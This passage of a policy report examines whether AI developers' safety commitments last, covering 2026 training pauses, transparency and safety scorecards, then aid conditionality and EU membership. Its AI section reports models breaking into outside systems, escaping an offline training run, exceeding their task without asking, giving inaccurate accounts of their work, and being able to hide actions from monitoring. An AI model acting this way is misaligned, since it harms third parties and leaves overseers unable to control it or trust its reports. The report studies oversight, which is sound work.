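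Developers gave the institute access to their models without a legal duty to do so. One likely reason is that the institute is the other party to the promise and can tell when a developer withholds a model. Developers also learn about faults that could hurt them later, and they give up little by granting access, since the institute can't block a release. OpenAI launched Astra after the tests, but the launched version had safeguards that the testers had deliberately removed for their tests.

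The record since 2023 consists of scattered observations of different companies, so its apparent slow rise doesn't show that Google, for instance, now hands over its models earlier than it did in March 2025.

### The pauses of 2026

OpenAI and Anthropic stopped some of their work after their models' break-ins in the summer of 2026. OpenAI stopped some work again in September, after a model reached the internet from a training run that was supposed to be offline. Much of this work was *reinforcement learning* (RL), in which a model learns by trial and error to earn a reward and may learn to cheat to get it.

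| Company | What it stopped or delayed | When | What followed |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | RL training of its latest models intended for release | Two weeks, announced 18 August | Resumed with stricter security |
| Anthropic | Outside cyber tests of unreleased models | Several weeks | Resumed by 31 August with new rules for testers |
| Anthropic | Higher-risk RL environments for unreleased models | Several weeks | Most RL resumed by 31 August, but some environments stayed paused |
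| OpenAI | Training, evaluation and tool use with its most capable models | From 20 September | Training resumed on 1 October, without internet access |
| OpenAI | Release of GPT-6.1 Astra | Planned for October | Shelved by 28 September |
| Anthropic | Release of its newest model | Reported 30 November | Delayed by at least six weeks |

OpenAI said in August that its standards for monitoring, alignment and security had to "stay ahead" of the risks of developing models internally. It used the pause to make its research systems more secure and extend its monitoring, which had covered the runs it considered riskiest but not every run in which a model used tools. OpenAI kept its largest planned reinforcement learning run on hold for longer while it tested its safeguards on smaller ones. It reported "great cost and delays to frontier research", and estimated that the new monitoring used roughly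 20% as much computing power as running the models being monitored.

Anthropic blamed the incidents on weak operational security and two faults in its models: motivated reasoning and a willingness to do harm in pursuit of a narrow task. It moved about 150 product engineers to security work, according to ITPro's *Anthropic resumes model testing after recent cyber incidents*. It also built a detector that blocks a model's attempt to escape a test, ends the task and alerts a person, according to CNA's *Anthropic resumes AI cyber evaluations after Claude hacking incidents*.

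OpenAI shelved GPT-6.1 Astra because, in internal tests, the model sometimes went beyond its task without asking and gave inaccurate accounts of what it had done. Saachi Jain, OpenAI's head of safety systems, said that it "didn't quite meet the bar" (Rai, 2026, *OpenAI shelves next-gen GPT-6.1 Astra model release over safety concerns*). The company had made the model more persistent at difficult tasks, and Jain described a trade-off between persistence and staying within its authority (Mint, *OpenAI pauses GPT-6.1 Astra release over safety concerns*).

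OpenAI's decision not to release the model is some of the best evidence that a developer will put safety ahead of a launch. OpenAI had planned to put the model into ChatGPT and its coding product, Codex, within weeks. However, it gave up only an upgrade, since GPT-6 Astra was already available, and outsiders can't tell whether it set its safety standard before or after seeing the results.

### Whether promises caused the pauses

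None of these pauses followed a summit or a signing. Anthropic had removed its main pause pledge in February, and its new roadmap sets public goals that are "no hard commitments", as GovAI notes. It still stopped work that summer, so a developer can evidently pause without having pledged to.

OpenAI's case is less clear. It attributed its slower work on Astra to the Preparedness Framework, according to Axios' *OpenAI slows release of Astra model citing cyber capabilities* (2026). In another post, OpenAI said the RL pause carried out a commitment to slow or stop when it can't make a system safe enough. But that commitment is so loose that OpenAI could cite it after almost any pause. In its August announcement, OpenAI also said it needed an approach that went beyond the framework.

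The incidents themselves explain more, because a model that breaks into another company's systems can drive away its developer's customers and attract regulators. By late August, European regulators were already in talks with both companies. In terms of the simple model, the incidents raised the private benefit of safety work and the likely penalty for neglecting it, so compliance rose without a milestone.

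### Whether the changes lasted

A pause is supposed to end, so a short one isn't a sign that a commitment is weakening. Axios' *OpenAI blinks first in AI safety standoff* (2026) reports that Helen Toner, a former OpenAI board member, argued that what matters is whether companies give themselves "enough time" to meet reasonable safety standards. By that test, the length of a pause matters less than whether the safeguards that justified restarting stay in place.

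OpenAI's August safeguards did not prevent another incident on 20 September, about a month after it announced them. Under the August rules, staff should pause an activity when monitoring detects a likely violation of a critical security boundary, unless they can establish within 30 minutes that the alarm is false. According to Mint, monitoring raised an alert after 15 minutes, but OpenAI took about two and a half more hours to stop the run. That is far longer than the rule suggests, though OpenAI may not have put the alert in the most serious class at first, in which case the 30-minute limit would not have applied.

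This second failure led OpenAI to tighten its safeguards. It stopped much more than it had in August, and before restarting, it had teams of AI agents attack its defences. The agents escaped their test environments and reached the live internet, and OpenAI repaired the weaknesses they had used. It also improved its systems for shutting down a run, according to The Tribune's *OpenAI resumes frontier AI model training after 11-day pause over security concerns*. The Hans India's *OpenAI resumes AI training without live internet* reports that models in training now work with stored copies of web pages, because OpenAI concluded that "no internet access" was the responsible approach for the time being.

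OpenAI announced on 23 October, in *Securing our frontier model training environment*, that training had resumed three weeks earlier. Anthropic described its RL pause only after most of the work had restarted. People outside the companies therefore had no chance to object that either was restarting too soon.

Independent checks remain limited. In October, METR and Redwood Research, an AI safety organisation, reported on a pilot review they had done of OpenAI's internal systems earlier in the year. They had found several weaknesses, including one that agents could have used to hide hundreds of actions from monitoring. OpenAI told them it had patched all the weaknesses that affected its production safeguards, but they had not verified the fixes, according to The Straits Times' *OpenAI resumes frontier AI training after security overhaul* (2026).

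The latest sign is more encouraging. *Anthropic announces six-week delay for latest frontier model to address security* (Johnson, 2026) reported on 30 November that Anthropic was holding back its newest model to develop new protections. Its chief executive, Dario Amodei, said he could extend the delay if he was not satisfied with progress by January. Anthropic had disclosed its first incidents four months earlier, and they were apparently still affecting what it did.

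### What separates the practices that held

The precision of a promise doesn't explain the difference. OpenAI's compute pledge failed even though it specified a percentage and a period, which is more than most safety commitments do. Anthropic's summer pauses happened without a comparable promise.

How soon neglect would hurt the developer seems to matter more. A company that denies resources to a long-term research team loses nothing for years, and one that publishes a model card three weeks late gets some bad press after the launch has succeeded. But government testers notice at once if a company withholds a model from them, and if it leaves a training environment insecure, the model may break out the following week.

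If this is right, some of the 2026 measures will last longer than others. The stronger barriers around training are mostly built, so keeping them costs relatively little, though OpenAI will have to update them as its models find new ways through. Monitoring is more likely to be cut, because OpenAI has to pay for it on every run. After a year without an incident, managers would be tempted to save that money and might reasonably ask whether the monitoring was still necessary. Any decline would be visible if OpenAI regularly published the share of its tool-using runs that it monitors and how long it takes to stop a run after a serious alert.

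Staff who would resist such a cut are another protection, and OpenAI has lost several. Axios reported that OpenAI's previous head of safety systems, Johannes Heidecke, and two other senior people with backgrounds in safety or alignment had recently left as of August. But OpenAI filled Heidecke's post, and his successor publicly defended the decision to shelve GPT-6.1 Astra.

Competition is the biggest unknown. In August both companies stopped some of their work at about the same time, so neither gave the other much of a lead. Amodei may have a harder choice in January. If a rival has released a comparable model by then and Anthropic still extends its delay because the protections aren't ready, that will be much stronger evidence of lasting restraint than anything either company did in the summer.

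## Repeated public scoring of AI developers

Since 2023, outside researchers have publicly graded AI developers about once a year. A bad grade brings no fine and can damage only a developer's reputation, but each new edition can damage it again. Public scoring is therefore a weak but continuing incentive. Two scorecards, and a reporting scheme that the OECD runs for the G7 governments, have existed long enough to give some idea of whether companies keep responding.

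### The Foundation Model Transparency Index

A *foundation model* is a large general-purpose model that developers can adapt to many uses. Researchers at Stanford and other universities score the companies that build these models on 100 indicators of what they tell the public, such as how much computing power went into training and how the company enforces its rules for users. The scores measure disclosure, so a company could score well by candidly describing poor safety work.

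The average score was 37 out of 100 in October 2023, 58 in May 2024 and 41 in December 2025. Stanford HAI's *AI Index Report 2026* (2026) describes this as a decline in transparency after an improvement the year before, though both changes are smaller than they look.

In 2023, the researchers looked for what ten companies had already published. In 2024, they asked companies to write reports for the index, and 14 did. Companies used these reports to reveal new information on 16.6 indicators on average, which accounted for much of the rise, according to *The 2025 Foundation Model Transparency Index* (Wan, Klyman and colleagues, 2025). At AI21 Labs, Aleph Alpha and Writer, new facts supplied roughly half of all the points. Some of these facts were easy to reveal, such as that a company used no human labour to create its training data. Companies often keep others secret, such as the amount of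 computing power used in training. The public learned from both kinds of disclosure, but a score of 58 reflects what companies disclose when asked, which is more than they disclose unprompted.

The lower scores in 2025 are not directly comparable with those from 2024, because the researchers changed most of the test and the group of companies was different. They wrote 55 new indicators, adapted 36 from old ones and left nine unchanged. Some indicators became stricter. A company could previously earn a point for a vague description of what its model could do, but in 2025 it had to list the abilities it had specifically trained for. Five of the 14 companies from 2024 were missing, and the four new ones (Alibaba, DeepSeek, Midjourney and xAI) scored between 14 and 32.

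Averaging the individual scores of the same companies in each edition removes the second problem.

| Edition | All companies scored | The six scored every time | Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI |
|---|---|---|---|
| October 2023 | 37 | 36 | 45 |
| May 2024 | 58 | about 53 | 52 |
| December 2025 | 41 | 43 | 38 |

The average for the six is still above its 2023 level only because they include AI21 Labs and Amazon, which started very low. The average for the other four, all leading developers, ended lower than it began because Meta and OpenAI lost more points than Anthropic and Google gained. For the nine companies scored in both 2024 and 2025, the average fell by only five or six points, so about two-thirds of the headline fall of 17 points came from the change in which companies were scored. But large rises at two of the nine held that average up, and the median for the nine fell from 55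 to 41.

### What companies stopped disclosing

Stricter indicators can't explain why a company would withhold a fact it used to give. OpenAI named Microsoft Azure as its source of computing power in 2024 but named no source in 2025. AI21 Labs had given the size of its training data and the energy it used in training, but gave neither for its newer model. Meta had published the categories of harmful behaviour it restricted in Llama 2, but Wan and colleagues found nothing similar for Llama 4. All three companies wrote their own reports in both years, so the researchers did not miss the information.

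Meta's score fell from 60 to 31, with losses in all three parts of the index. Stanford HAI's *Transparency in AI is on the Decline* (2025) adds that Meta released no technical report for Llama 4. Mistral's score fell further, from 55 to 18, but its fall is harder to interpret. Mistral did not write a report in 2025, so the researchers searched for the information themselves, and companies without their own reports scored about half as much as those that wrote one. Mistral's main model had also changed from one with public weights to a closed one.

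IBM's score rose from 64 to 95 and Writer's from 56 to 72, despite the stricter indicators. AI21 Labs' score fell after 2024, but at 66 it is still far above its 2023 score of 25. These three companies sell mainly to other businesses, and Wan and colleagues suggest that such customers want more information because they take on some of the model's risks when they build products on it. In the simple model of a single developer, the three have a larger private benefit from disclosure. Amazon's score of only 39 weakens this explanation a little, since Amazon also sells mainly to businesses.

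Participation fell more clearly than the scores. In 2024, 14 of the 19 companies the researchers contacted agreed to write a report (74%), compared with seven of 23 in 2025 (30%), according to Stanford CRFM's *The Foundation Model Transparency Index* (2025). The researchers asked more companies the second time, which lowers the percentage, but the number of reports also halved. All seven companies had taken part before. Of those that did not take part in 2025, one said its team was too busy and another said it did not see itself as an AI developer.

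The researchers scored six companies that had not written reports, including Anthropic, which still discussed its scores with them at length. But Microsoft, Apple and Nvidia declined to take part and received no score. As with a voluntary certificate, a company that expected a bad result could avoid it by opting out.

Disclosures about the security of model weights are one sign that repeated questions do some good. Wang and colleagues had found public information on how companies protected their weights for only five of the 16 White House signatories. In the 2025 index, eight of 13 companies disclosed such measures, and Wan and colleagues say that some did so because of the index. The two studies covered different companies and set different standards, so the improvement may be smaller than it looks.

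The researchers do not appear to have published a 2026 edition, so there is only one measurement after the 2024 peak, which is not enough to tell a lasting decline from one bad year. The 2025 edition took the team a year to produce, and the incentive could lapse if this small group of academics runs out of time or money. Wan and colleagues also expect a new European duty to publish summaries of training data to raise scores, so it may be hard to tell whether a rise in the next edition results from the law or from public scoring.

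### The AI Safety Index

The Future of Life Institute, a non-profit that works on large-scale risks from technology, grades safety practices more broadly. Its staff collect public documents and survey answers from each company. A panel of outside experts grades the company from A to F in six areas, such as risk assessment and safety frameworks. The institute averages the experts' grades and keeps the individual ones confidential, so readers can't see how much the panel disagreed.

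The first edition of the Future of Life Institute's AI Safety Index, in late 2024, covered six companies, and the second, in July 2025, covered seven. According to *Google DeepMind Falls Behind OpenAI in Latest Safety Review* (Hardin, 2025), OpenAI overtook Google DeepMind in the second edition partly because it had published its whistleblowing policy and answered the survey. DeepSeek and Zhipu (now Z.ai) both failed. The grades for the two latest editions come from the Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index* (2025) and *AI Safety Index* (2026). On the index's scale, an A is worth 4 and a C is worth 2.

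| Company | Overall, December 2025 | Overall, July 2026 | Safety frameworks, December 2025 | Safety frameworks, July 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | C+ (2.67) | C+ (2.66) | C+ | B- |
| OpenAI | C+ (2.31) | C (2.28) | C+ | C+ |
| Google DeepMind | C (2.08) | C (2.01) | C+ | C |
| Meta | D (1.10) | D+ (1.32) | D+ | C- |
| Z.ai | D (1.12) | D- (0.88) | D- | D- |
| Alibaba Cloud | D- (0.98) | D- (0.87) | F | D- |
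| xAI | D (1.17) | F (0.65) | D+ | D |
| DeepSeek | D (1.02) | F (0.47) | F | F |
| Mistral | Not graded | F (0.33) | Not graded | F |

Small changes in these grades mean little. OpenAI dropped from C+ to C because its score fell by 0.03. DeepSeek went from failing to a D and back to failing within a year, which could reflect its conduct or the panel. Between the last two editions, two of the eight reviewers left and one joined, and the number of indicators rose from 35 to 37.

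### An unchanged grade and a weaker pledge

Anthropic's overall grade hardly changed in the year to July 2026, even though the panel criticised Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Meta in that month's edition for weakening or dropping their pause pledges. A weakened pledge can have little effect on the overall grade because the grade covers so much else. If the six areas count equally, a company that drops a full letter grade in one area loses only 0.17 of a grade point overall. Between December and July, Anthropic's grades fell in risk assessment and information sharing and rose in the other four areas, and the changes roughly cancelled out.

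More surprisingly, Anthropic's grade for safety frameworks rose from C+ to B- in the first edition after the company removed its main pause pledge. Meta's grade in the same area also rose after its April 2026 revision. OpenAI and Google DeepMind made their revisions before the December edition, so the latest change in their grades is weak evidence about the pledges.

The likely explanation is that the panel grades each framework as it stands, against a fixed idea of good practice, so a company that drops one important promise can make up for it by adding other things. The panel praised Anthropic's commitments to outside audits and the greater detail in Meta's framework, although the Future of Life Institute advised Anthropic to reverse its retreat on pausing. This fits the mix of weakened and added promises that Zhu found in the texts.

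So an unchanged grade is poor evidence that a company has kept its earlier commitments, and it can hide changes in what the company does. In December 2025, Anthropic had the best grade in every area, but the Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index Report* (2025) noted that the company's latest risk assessment did not include a human uplift trial, which tests whether people with access to a model become better at a dangerous task. Anthropic's complaint that such trials take too long may explain this, but a reader who saw only the grade would not know the trial was missing.

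### The institute's position and Mistral's objection

The institute is not a neutral grader, because it wants binding rules and so has an interest in finding that voluntary ones fail. Its president, Max Tegmark, said in 2025 that self-regulation was not working and that binding safety standards were "the only solution". In February 2026, the institute launched a multimillion-dollar campaign for AI regulation. Axios points out that several members of the panel share the institute's concerns about advanced AI.

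This is a good reason to be careful about the level of the grades, since a less worried panel might have given Anthropic a B. It matters less for changes over time, as long as the panel is equally strict in each edition. The panel also doesn't seem determined to show decline, since Meta's grade improved and Anthropic's stayed the same just after a retreat that the reviewers strongly disliked.

Mistral told Axios that the index penalises companies that release their model weights, whose customers can adapt the models and add whatever safety controls they need. The objection has some merit, because a developer that publishes its weights gives up much of its control over how people use the model, and a panel that looks for the developer's own safeguards will find fewer. But a company that publishes its weights can also publish a safety framework, which Mistral had promised to do in Seoul. Mistral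 also did not answer the institute's survey.

*AI Company Safety Practices Fall Short of Public Commitments* (Cumming, 2025) reported that five of eight companies answered that survey in December 2025. Five of nine did in July 2026. Tegmark told Axios that there had been almost no interest at first, and he took the answers as a sign that companies care. But the number of companies answering did not grow between those two editions, as Meta started answering and xAI stopped.

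### The Hiroshima reports

The OECD, an organisation of mostly rich countries, launched its reporting framework in February 2025 to monitor a code of conduct for AI developers that the G7 had agreed in 2023. Companies describe how they manage risks, and the OECD publishes their answers in full without grading them. No company can therefore be ranked last, but readers can notice when a company hasn't taken part.

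The OECD's *A milestone in international AI transparency* lists the first 19 organisations to report, including Anthropic, Google, Microsoft, OpenAI, several Japanese technology companies and a preparatory school. The first round eventually produced 25 reports, according to the OECD's *Hiroshima AI Reporting Framework*.

The OECD introduced a simpler version in May 2026 and published the names of more than 50 organisations that had promised to use it (OECD, 2026). At least 12 of the original 19 were on the list, including Microsoft and OpenAI, but Anthropic, AI21 Labs and the Japanese company NTT were not. The listed organisations had only promised to report, so the list is weak evidence of who actually returned.

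Even a company that keeps its promise may not report every year. OECD's *Pilot for the Hiroshima AI Reporting Framework 2.0* says organisations must complete the framework at least every 12 months, but the announcement of the new version only "invited" them to update annually. The cut-off for inclusion in the OECD's next review was 1 September 2026, more than a year after it published the first reports. Some companies may have waited for the new form, which would be a reasonable excuse for missing a single annual update.

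A new report also doesn't show that a company has kept up its practices, because organisations attest to the accuracy of their own answers. Brookings recommended stronger verification after studying the first round. Anthropic's absence from the 2026 list is equally weak evidence that its safety work has declined, since the company answered the Future of Life Institute's survey and publishes its own risk reports.

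### Whether repetition is enough

Repeated public scoring alone does not appear to sustain disclosure. It makes it very likely that someone will notice when a company stops disclosing, but it does much less to increase what the company loses by stopping. Among the six companies scored every time in the Transparency Index, Meta fell from first in 2023 to last in 2025, and OpenAI fell from second to fifth. If a low score hurt a company badly, both would have had good reason to defend their positions.

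Most of the companies that kept disclosing had another reason to do so, such as customers who wanted the information. The others made an effort for the 2024 edition, when the researchers first asked for reports, but half of them did not write another.

The scorers could discourage companies from withdrawing by grading prominent companies that refuse to take part, and by listing separately every fact a company has stopped disclosing and every promise it has dropped since the last edition. In July 2026, such a list would have shown Anthropic's abandoned pause pledge next to its unchanged C+.

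## Reforms promised for aid and for European Union membership

Aid lenders and the European Union can penalise a broken promise much more heavily than those who publicly score AI developers can, because lenders can withhold money and the EU can withhold membership. Since 1980 the World Bank and other lenders have made billions of dollars in loans depend on economic reforms, and the EU has made membership depend on a long list of laws and institutions. Economists and political scientists call this *conditionality*, and they have studied what governments did after they received the money or joined.

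### How an adjustment loan worked

Before 1980 most development loans paid for projects such as roads and dams. A *structural adjustment loan* instead gave a government foreign currency for its general needs. In return the government agreed to change its policies, for instance by lowering tariffs, lifting price controls or selling state companies. The lender usually paid in instalments, or *tranches*, releasing the first when the loan began and each later one when its staff judged that the government had met the conditions for it.

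Suppose a reform loses a government political support that it values at $10 million a year. A lender offers $60 million, half at once and half after a year of reform. The government keeps the reform for that year because the second $30 million is worth more to it than the lost support. After the second payment, the government would keep losing support but receive no more money, so a government that never wanted the reform will drop it. Collier (2001), in *Consensus Building, Knowledge, and Conditionality*, adds that a government that does want a reform normally doesn't need the aid to carry it out.

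Lenders often offer a government another loan, which should give it a reason to keep the promises it made for the last one. But this works only if lenders turn away governments that broke earlier promises.

### Kenya's maize market

Collier, then director of the World Bank's research group, wrote that Kenya's government had sold the Bank the same agricultural reform five times in 15 years. In a 1997 paper he had counted four times and said the government reversed the reform each time after receiving the money. He didn't list the loans behind the later count, but O'Brien and Ryan (1999) trace the reform from one loan to the next in *Aid and Reform in Africa*.

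It concerned maize, Kenya's staple food. A state board had a monopoly on buying the crop, and the government tightly restricted private traders moving it between districts. The board paid farmers a high fixed price while the government kept maize cheap in the cities. By 1987 the board's accumulated debts equalled 5% of Kenya's GDP.

| World Bank loan | What Kenya promised on maize | What Kenya did | What the Bank did |
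|---|---|---|---|
| 1980, $55 million | Free up the grain market | Made little progress | Lent again in 1982 |
| 1982, $130.9 million | Review maize marketing and carry out the recommendations | Complied "only to the letter", then brought controls back | Held up the second tranche for nine months, paid it, and dropped plans for a third loan of this kind |
| 1986, $40 million | Restructure the board | Did not restructure it | Lent again for agriculture in 1991 |
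| 1991, $75 million | Let traders move growing amounts of maize without a permit | Allowed loads of up to 44 bags in April 1991, stopped in July, resumed in early 1992, cancelled in November | Cancelled the second tranche |

These loans support Collier's complaint that the Bank kept paying for the same promise, but they don't fit his description of a reversal after every payment. Only the 1982 loan comes close, and in 1986 there was no reform to reverse.

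The 1991 loan is the most informative because Kenya dropped the reform while the Bank still had about $33 million to pay, so the loss of leverage after the last tranche can't explain the decision. The government apparently valued control of the maize trade more than the money. O'Brien and Ryan report that the board tried to pay large farmers promptly to keep their political support, while small farmers could wait months. Official commissions had recommended a smaller role for the state in the grain trade seven times between the Second World War and the 1980s, and governments had ignored them. The president, however, attributed the final cancellation to a worsening drought.

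Kenya kept other reforms much better. It ended all price controls by 1994 and cut its average tariff from 49% in 1987 to 17% in 1997. It also abolished its licensing system for foreign currency, although the World Bank, in a 1990 loan, had asked it only to manage the system better. Businesses had complained about the controls for years, and a small group of officials in the key ministries had worked steadily to remove them. The maize reform had supporters in the finance ministry, but it threatened people the government needed.

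### What predicted success

In *What Explains the Success or Failure of Structural Adjustment Programmes?*, Dollar and Svensson (2000) studied 220 reform programmes supported by the World Bank from 1980 to 1995. They used ratings from the Bank's evaluation department, which reports to the board of directors, not to the managers who make the loans. Its evaluators visited each country after the loan had closed and judged whether reform had happened, for example whether trade had become freer. The evaluators rated 36% of the programmes as failures.

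For 182 of the loans, Dollar and Svensson also had figures on the Bank's own effort.

| | 117 successful loans | 65 failed loans |
|---|---|---|
| Democratically elected government | 50% | 32% |
| Average number of government crises during the reform | 0.08 | 0.23 |
| Staff-weeks the Bank spent on preparation | 141 | 128 |
| Staff-weeks the Bank spent on supervision | 69 | 101 |
| Number of conditions | 45 | 44 |
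| Size of loan | $160 million | $153 million |

Successful and failed loans were almost the same size and had almost the same number of conditions, but the borrowing governments differed much more. Dollar and Svensson estimated how the chance of success varied with whether voters had elected the government, how long it had held power, how stable it was and how ethnically divided the country was. With stability and ethnic division at their averages, a recently elected government had about a 95% chance of success, and an authoritarian leader who had been in power for 13 years had about a 65% chance. Instability and deep ethnic division lowered the chance.

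These four features correctly predicted 75% of the outcomes, but predicting success every time would have been right about 64% of the time. Politics clearly mattered, but it left many individual results unexplained.

The Bank spent almost 50% more staff time supervising the loans that failed. Supervision presumably didn't cause the failures, since the Bank sends more people when a programme gets into trouble. To separate the two effects, Dollar and Svensson used facts that influenced how much staff time a loan received but had no apparent influence on its success, such as the size of the country's population. They found no relationship between the staff time these facts predicted and the loan's success.

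They conclude that lenders should look for governments that already want to reform, because extra conditions and staff won't make other governments want to. They use Zambia as an example of lending to a government that didn't. In the 1980s the Bank approved four adjustment loans, worth $212 million in total, to Zambia's long-serving, unelected government and paid out more than 98% of the money. The Bank's evaluators later rated three of the four programmes as failures.

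The evidence that the lender's effort doesn't matter is weaker than the evidence that politics does. Once Dollar and Svensson corrected for the rescue problem, the margins of error on their estimates for preparation and supervision roughly tripled. They found no effect, but they could have missed a moderate one. Every programme in the sample also had a loan behind it, so the study can't show whether governments would have reformed less without any loans. Dollar and Svensson acknowledge this, and they think loans may help a sincere government commit itself to reform. A government that wants to convince investors that a reform is permanent can point to the conditions it has accepted. But if more than a third of such programmes fail and the lender usually pays anyway, those conditions give investors little reason to believe the reform will last.

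The evaluators rated each programme only once, so their verdicts can't show whether reforms lasted, but Dollar and Svensson's check on those verdicts gives a hint. One year after the programmes closed, inflation had fallen by about 18 percentage points more in the successful cases than in the failed ones, and the gap grew to 25 points after two years and 33 after three. If governments had typically abandoned successful reforms soon after the last payment, the gap should have narrowed. But low inflation is only one aim of reform, and some of these governments may have been working towards another loan.

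### Why lenders paid for broken promises

A condition gives a government a reason to reform only if the government believes the lender will stop paying if it doesn't. *The institutional economics of foreign aid* (Svensson, 2006) reports that in 200 adjustment programmes, the share of the money lenders paid out was unrelated to whether the government carried out the reforms.

He attributes this to the way aid agencies budget. An agency first commits a sum to a country, and its staff later decide whether to pay it. By then there is usually no other use for the money, so withholding it gains the agency nothing, and unspent funds may lead to a smaller budget the following year. At Sweden's aid agency, many country departments paid out as much as 40% of their annual funds in the last two months of the year. Only 2% of the staff interviewed there said promotions depended on how well a person's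 past projects had performed. The people responsible for a loan have often moved to other jobs by the time anyone evaluates it.

Collier adds that lenders want their old loans repaid, and a government that loses its new loan is less likely to repay them. He also thinks aid can delay reform by relieving the financial crisis that might have forced a government to act. In ten case studies he describes, no aid package started a lasting reform. Once a government had begun reforming on its own, conditions were useful if they were few and the government had chosen them, because they showed its officials which changes had priority.

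The lender often detected the breach but imposed no penalty. In the earlier model of a single developer, this means the expected loss from a breach may be close to zero even if the chance of getting caught is close to one.

Lenders could be firm, as they were with Kenya. In November 1991 its main donors together suspended more than $400 million in general financial support over slow economic reform, corruption and one-party rule. They were able to do this because the end of the Cold War had removed a political reason for supporting the government. Within weeks Kenya legalised opposition parties, and it held multi-party elections in 1992 and 1997. There had also been riots and protests at home, so these changes were not due to the donors alone. The president still cancelled the maize reform a year into the freeze. Opposition parties, once legal, could defend their own existence, but small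 farmers and private traders had no comparable power to keep the grain market open.

Kenya eventually received about half the suspended money, after it resumed its reforms. *Conditionality and Aid Effectiveness Re-evaluated* concludes from the wider record that conditions can't force lasting reform on an unwilling government, but that donors can influence policy if they support a reform process that already exists.

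Svensson (2003), in *Why conditional aid does not work and what can be done*, proposed a way to make the threat to withhold money more believable. A donor would commit a sum to a group of countries and divide it later according to their relative performance. With $100 million for two countries, for example, it could pay $70 million to the one that reformed and $30 million to the one that didn't. The donor's staff would still spend the whole budget, but anything they paid the weaker performer would come out of the stronger one's share. Comparing the countries would also help the donor tell whether one had missed a target through lack of effort or because a fall in world prices had hurt the whole group. But if every country did badly, the least bad would still collect a large share.

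### Reforms on paper

Kenya's compliance with the letter of the maize condition is an example of a wider problem. In *Building State Capability*, Andrews, Pritchett and Woolcock (2017) argue that governments often adopt the laws and agencies that outsiders expect without gaining the ability to do what those laws and agencies are for. They call this *isomorphic mimicry*, after harmless animals that look like dangerous ones. A donor in Washington can check whether a country has passed a procurement law much more easily than how officials award contracts in a provincial town, so the government receives its money for passing the law. Isomorphic mimicry is closely related to decoupling in companies, except that a government may sincerely want the new agency to work but lack the staff to run it.

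Svensson gives an example from Uganda. In the early 1990s the central government, largely with donors' money, gave primary schools a grant for each pupil. Its accounts showed regular payments, and a World Bank analysis of them found nothing wrong. Researchers then visited 250 randomly chosen schools and compared their records with the government's. They found that only 13% of the money for 1991 to 1995 had reached the schools, and that most schools had received nothing. Local officials and politicians had taken the rest or spent it on other things.

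After the researchers published the result, the government began announcing each payment in the newspapers, so that head teachers and parents knew how much to expect and when. By 2001 schools were receiving 80% of their money on average. Svensson attributes a significant part of the improvement to the announcements, though not necessarily all of it. Donors had paid for years without finding the problem, while parents had a reason to complain whenever a payment failed to arrive. The announcements provided a continuing incentive and cost very little, but they worked because a school can easily tell whether it has been paid.

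Andrews, Pritchett and Woolcock similarly recommend starting with a problem that local people want to solve, trying a small change, and checking the results often. But copying an institution's form can still be useful, because a later reformer or a court can enforce a law that officials have ignored for five years.

### A test that comes round every year

In 2004 the United States Congress tried to avoid paying for promises by creating the Millennium Challenge Corporation, an aid agency that chose countries by what they had already done. Every year the agency published a scorecard for each poor country, using figures from outside organisations on subjects such as civil liberties, health spending and inflation. Under the rules it introduced for 2012, a country had to pass at least 10 of 20 indicators, beat the median of its income group on control of corruption and meet a minimum standard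 of democratic rights.

A country that passed could be considered for a five-year grant, often worth hundreds of millions of dollars. Because the test was repeated every year, a government that hoped for a grant couldn't let its standards slip after a good result. The agency could also end a grant early, as it did with Madagascar's in 2009 after a coup.

In *Does conditionality work?*, Öhler, Nunnenkamp and Dreher (2012) examined whether the scheme led governments to control corruption better, by comparing countries that stood to gain from it with other countries before and after it began. They found a marked improvement soon after the United States announced the scheme, when governments were still hoping to qualify. The effect then weakened, which they attribute to growing uncertainty about when the money would come and how much there would be.

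So an annual test did not sustain the effort on its own. A government that fought corruption for three years and received no grant would reasonably conclude that the reward was less likely than it had thought. The measure of corruption also weakens this evidence, because it combines surveys and expert opinions. Some of the early improvement could have been a change only in how observers saw these governments, and a real improvement could have taken years to change their opinions.

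Another disadvantage of using a median as the pass mark is that a country whose standards stay the same can fail because its neighbours improved. Similarly, a developer's score can fall when a scorer adds harder criteria. A fixed threshold would avoid this, but it would put no pressure on countries already well above it.

### Joining the European Union

EU membership is a much larger reward than any loan, and the EU grants it once. Any existing member can block a country from joining, but once the country has joined, the treaties give the others no way to expel it. They can suspend its voting rights for a serious and persistent breach of the EU's basic values, but only if they first agree unanimously that the breach exists.

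Eight formerly communist countries, including Hungary and Poland, joined the European Union in May 2004 after years of passing EU laws and reforming their courts and civil services. Early evidence suggested that they kept up these efforts after joining, though many observers had expected them to relax.

Sedelmeier (2008), in *After conditionality*, measured compliance by the legal cases that the European Commission opens against members for breaking EU law. In the first four years, virtually all the new members from central and eastern Europe had a better record than virtually all the old ones. One likely reason is that they had set up government offices before joining to handle the large volume of EU legislation, and kept those offices afterwards. They had already paid to set up the offices, which made further laws easier to adopt.

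Such cases measure some kinds of compliance better than others. The Commission can easily see that a country has missed the deadline for writing an EU rule into national law, but it is less likely to learn that factory inspectors ignore the rule.

Levitz and Pop-Eleches (2010), in *Why No Backsliding?*, looked more broadly at the quality of democracy and government before and after accession. They found that reform slowed but that the new members generally did not slide back. They pointed to incentives that accession had preserved or strengthened: these countries depended on EU money and trade, and their citizens could now travel and work in the West and compare governments there with their own.

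### Hungary and Poland

The Hungarian party Fidesz won two-thirds of the seats in parliament in April 2010, the same year Levitz and Pop-Eleches published their results. It used this majority to write a new constitution and to lower the retirement age for judges from 70 to 62, which removed many senior judges at once. The EU's Court of Justice ruled against the lower age in 2012, after the government had filled many of the posts. In 2019 Freedom House, an American organisation that rates political rights, downgraded Hungary from "free" to "partly free", making it the first EU member to receive that rating.

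In Poland, a government that took office in late 2015 gained control of the constitutional court and changed how the state appointed and disciplined judges. The Commission began the procedure for suspending Poland's voting rights in 2017, and the European Parliament did the same for Hungary in 2018. Neither country lost its vote. The decisive step needed every other member's agreement, so each could block it for the other.

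The reassuring conclusion of 2010 no longer holds for Hungary and Poland, two of the eight countries, but the loss of EU leverage doesn't by itself explain their slides. If it did, all eight countries should have begun to slide soon after 2004. Hungary's slide began six years after accession and Poland's eleven, each under a new government. Accession removed a barrier to backsliding, but whether a country slid then depended on its domestic politics, which agrees with what Dollar and Svensson found for loans.

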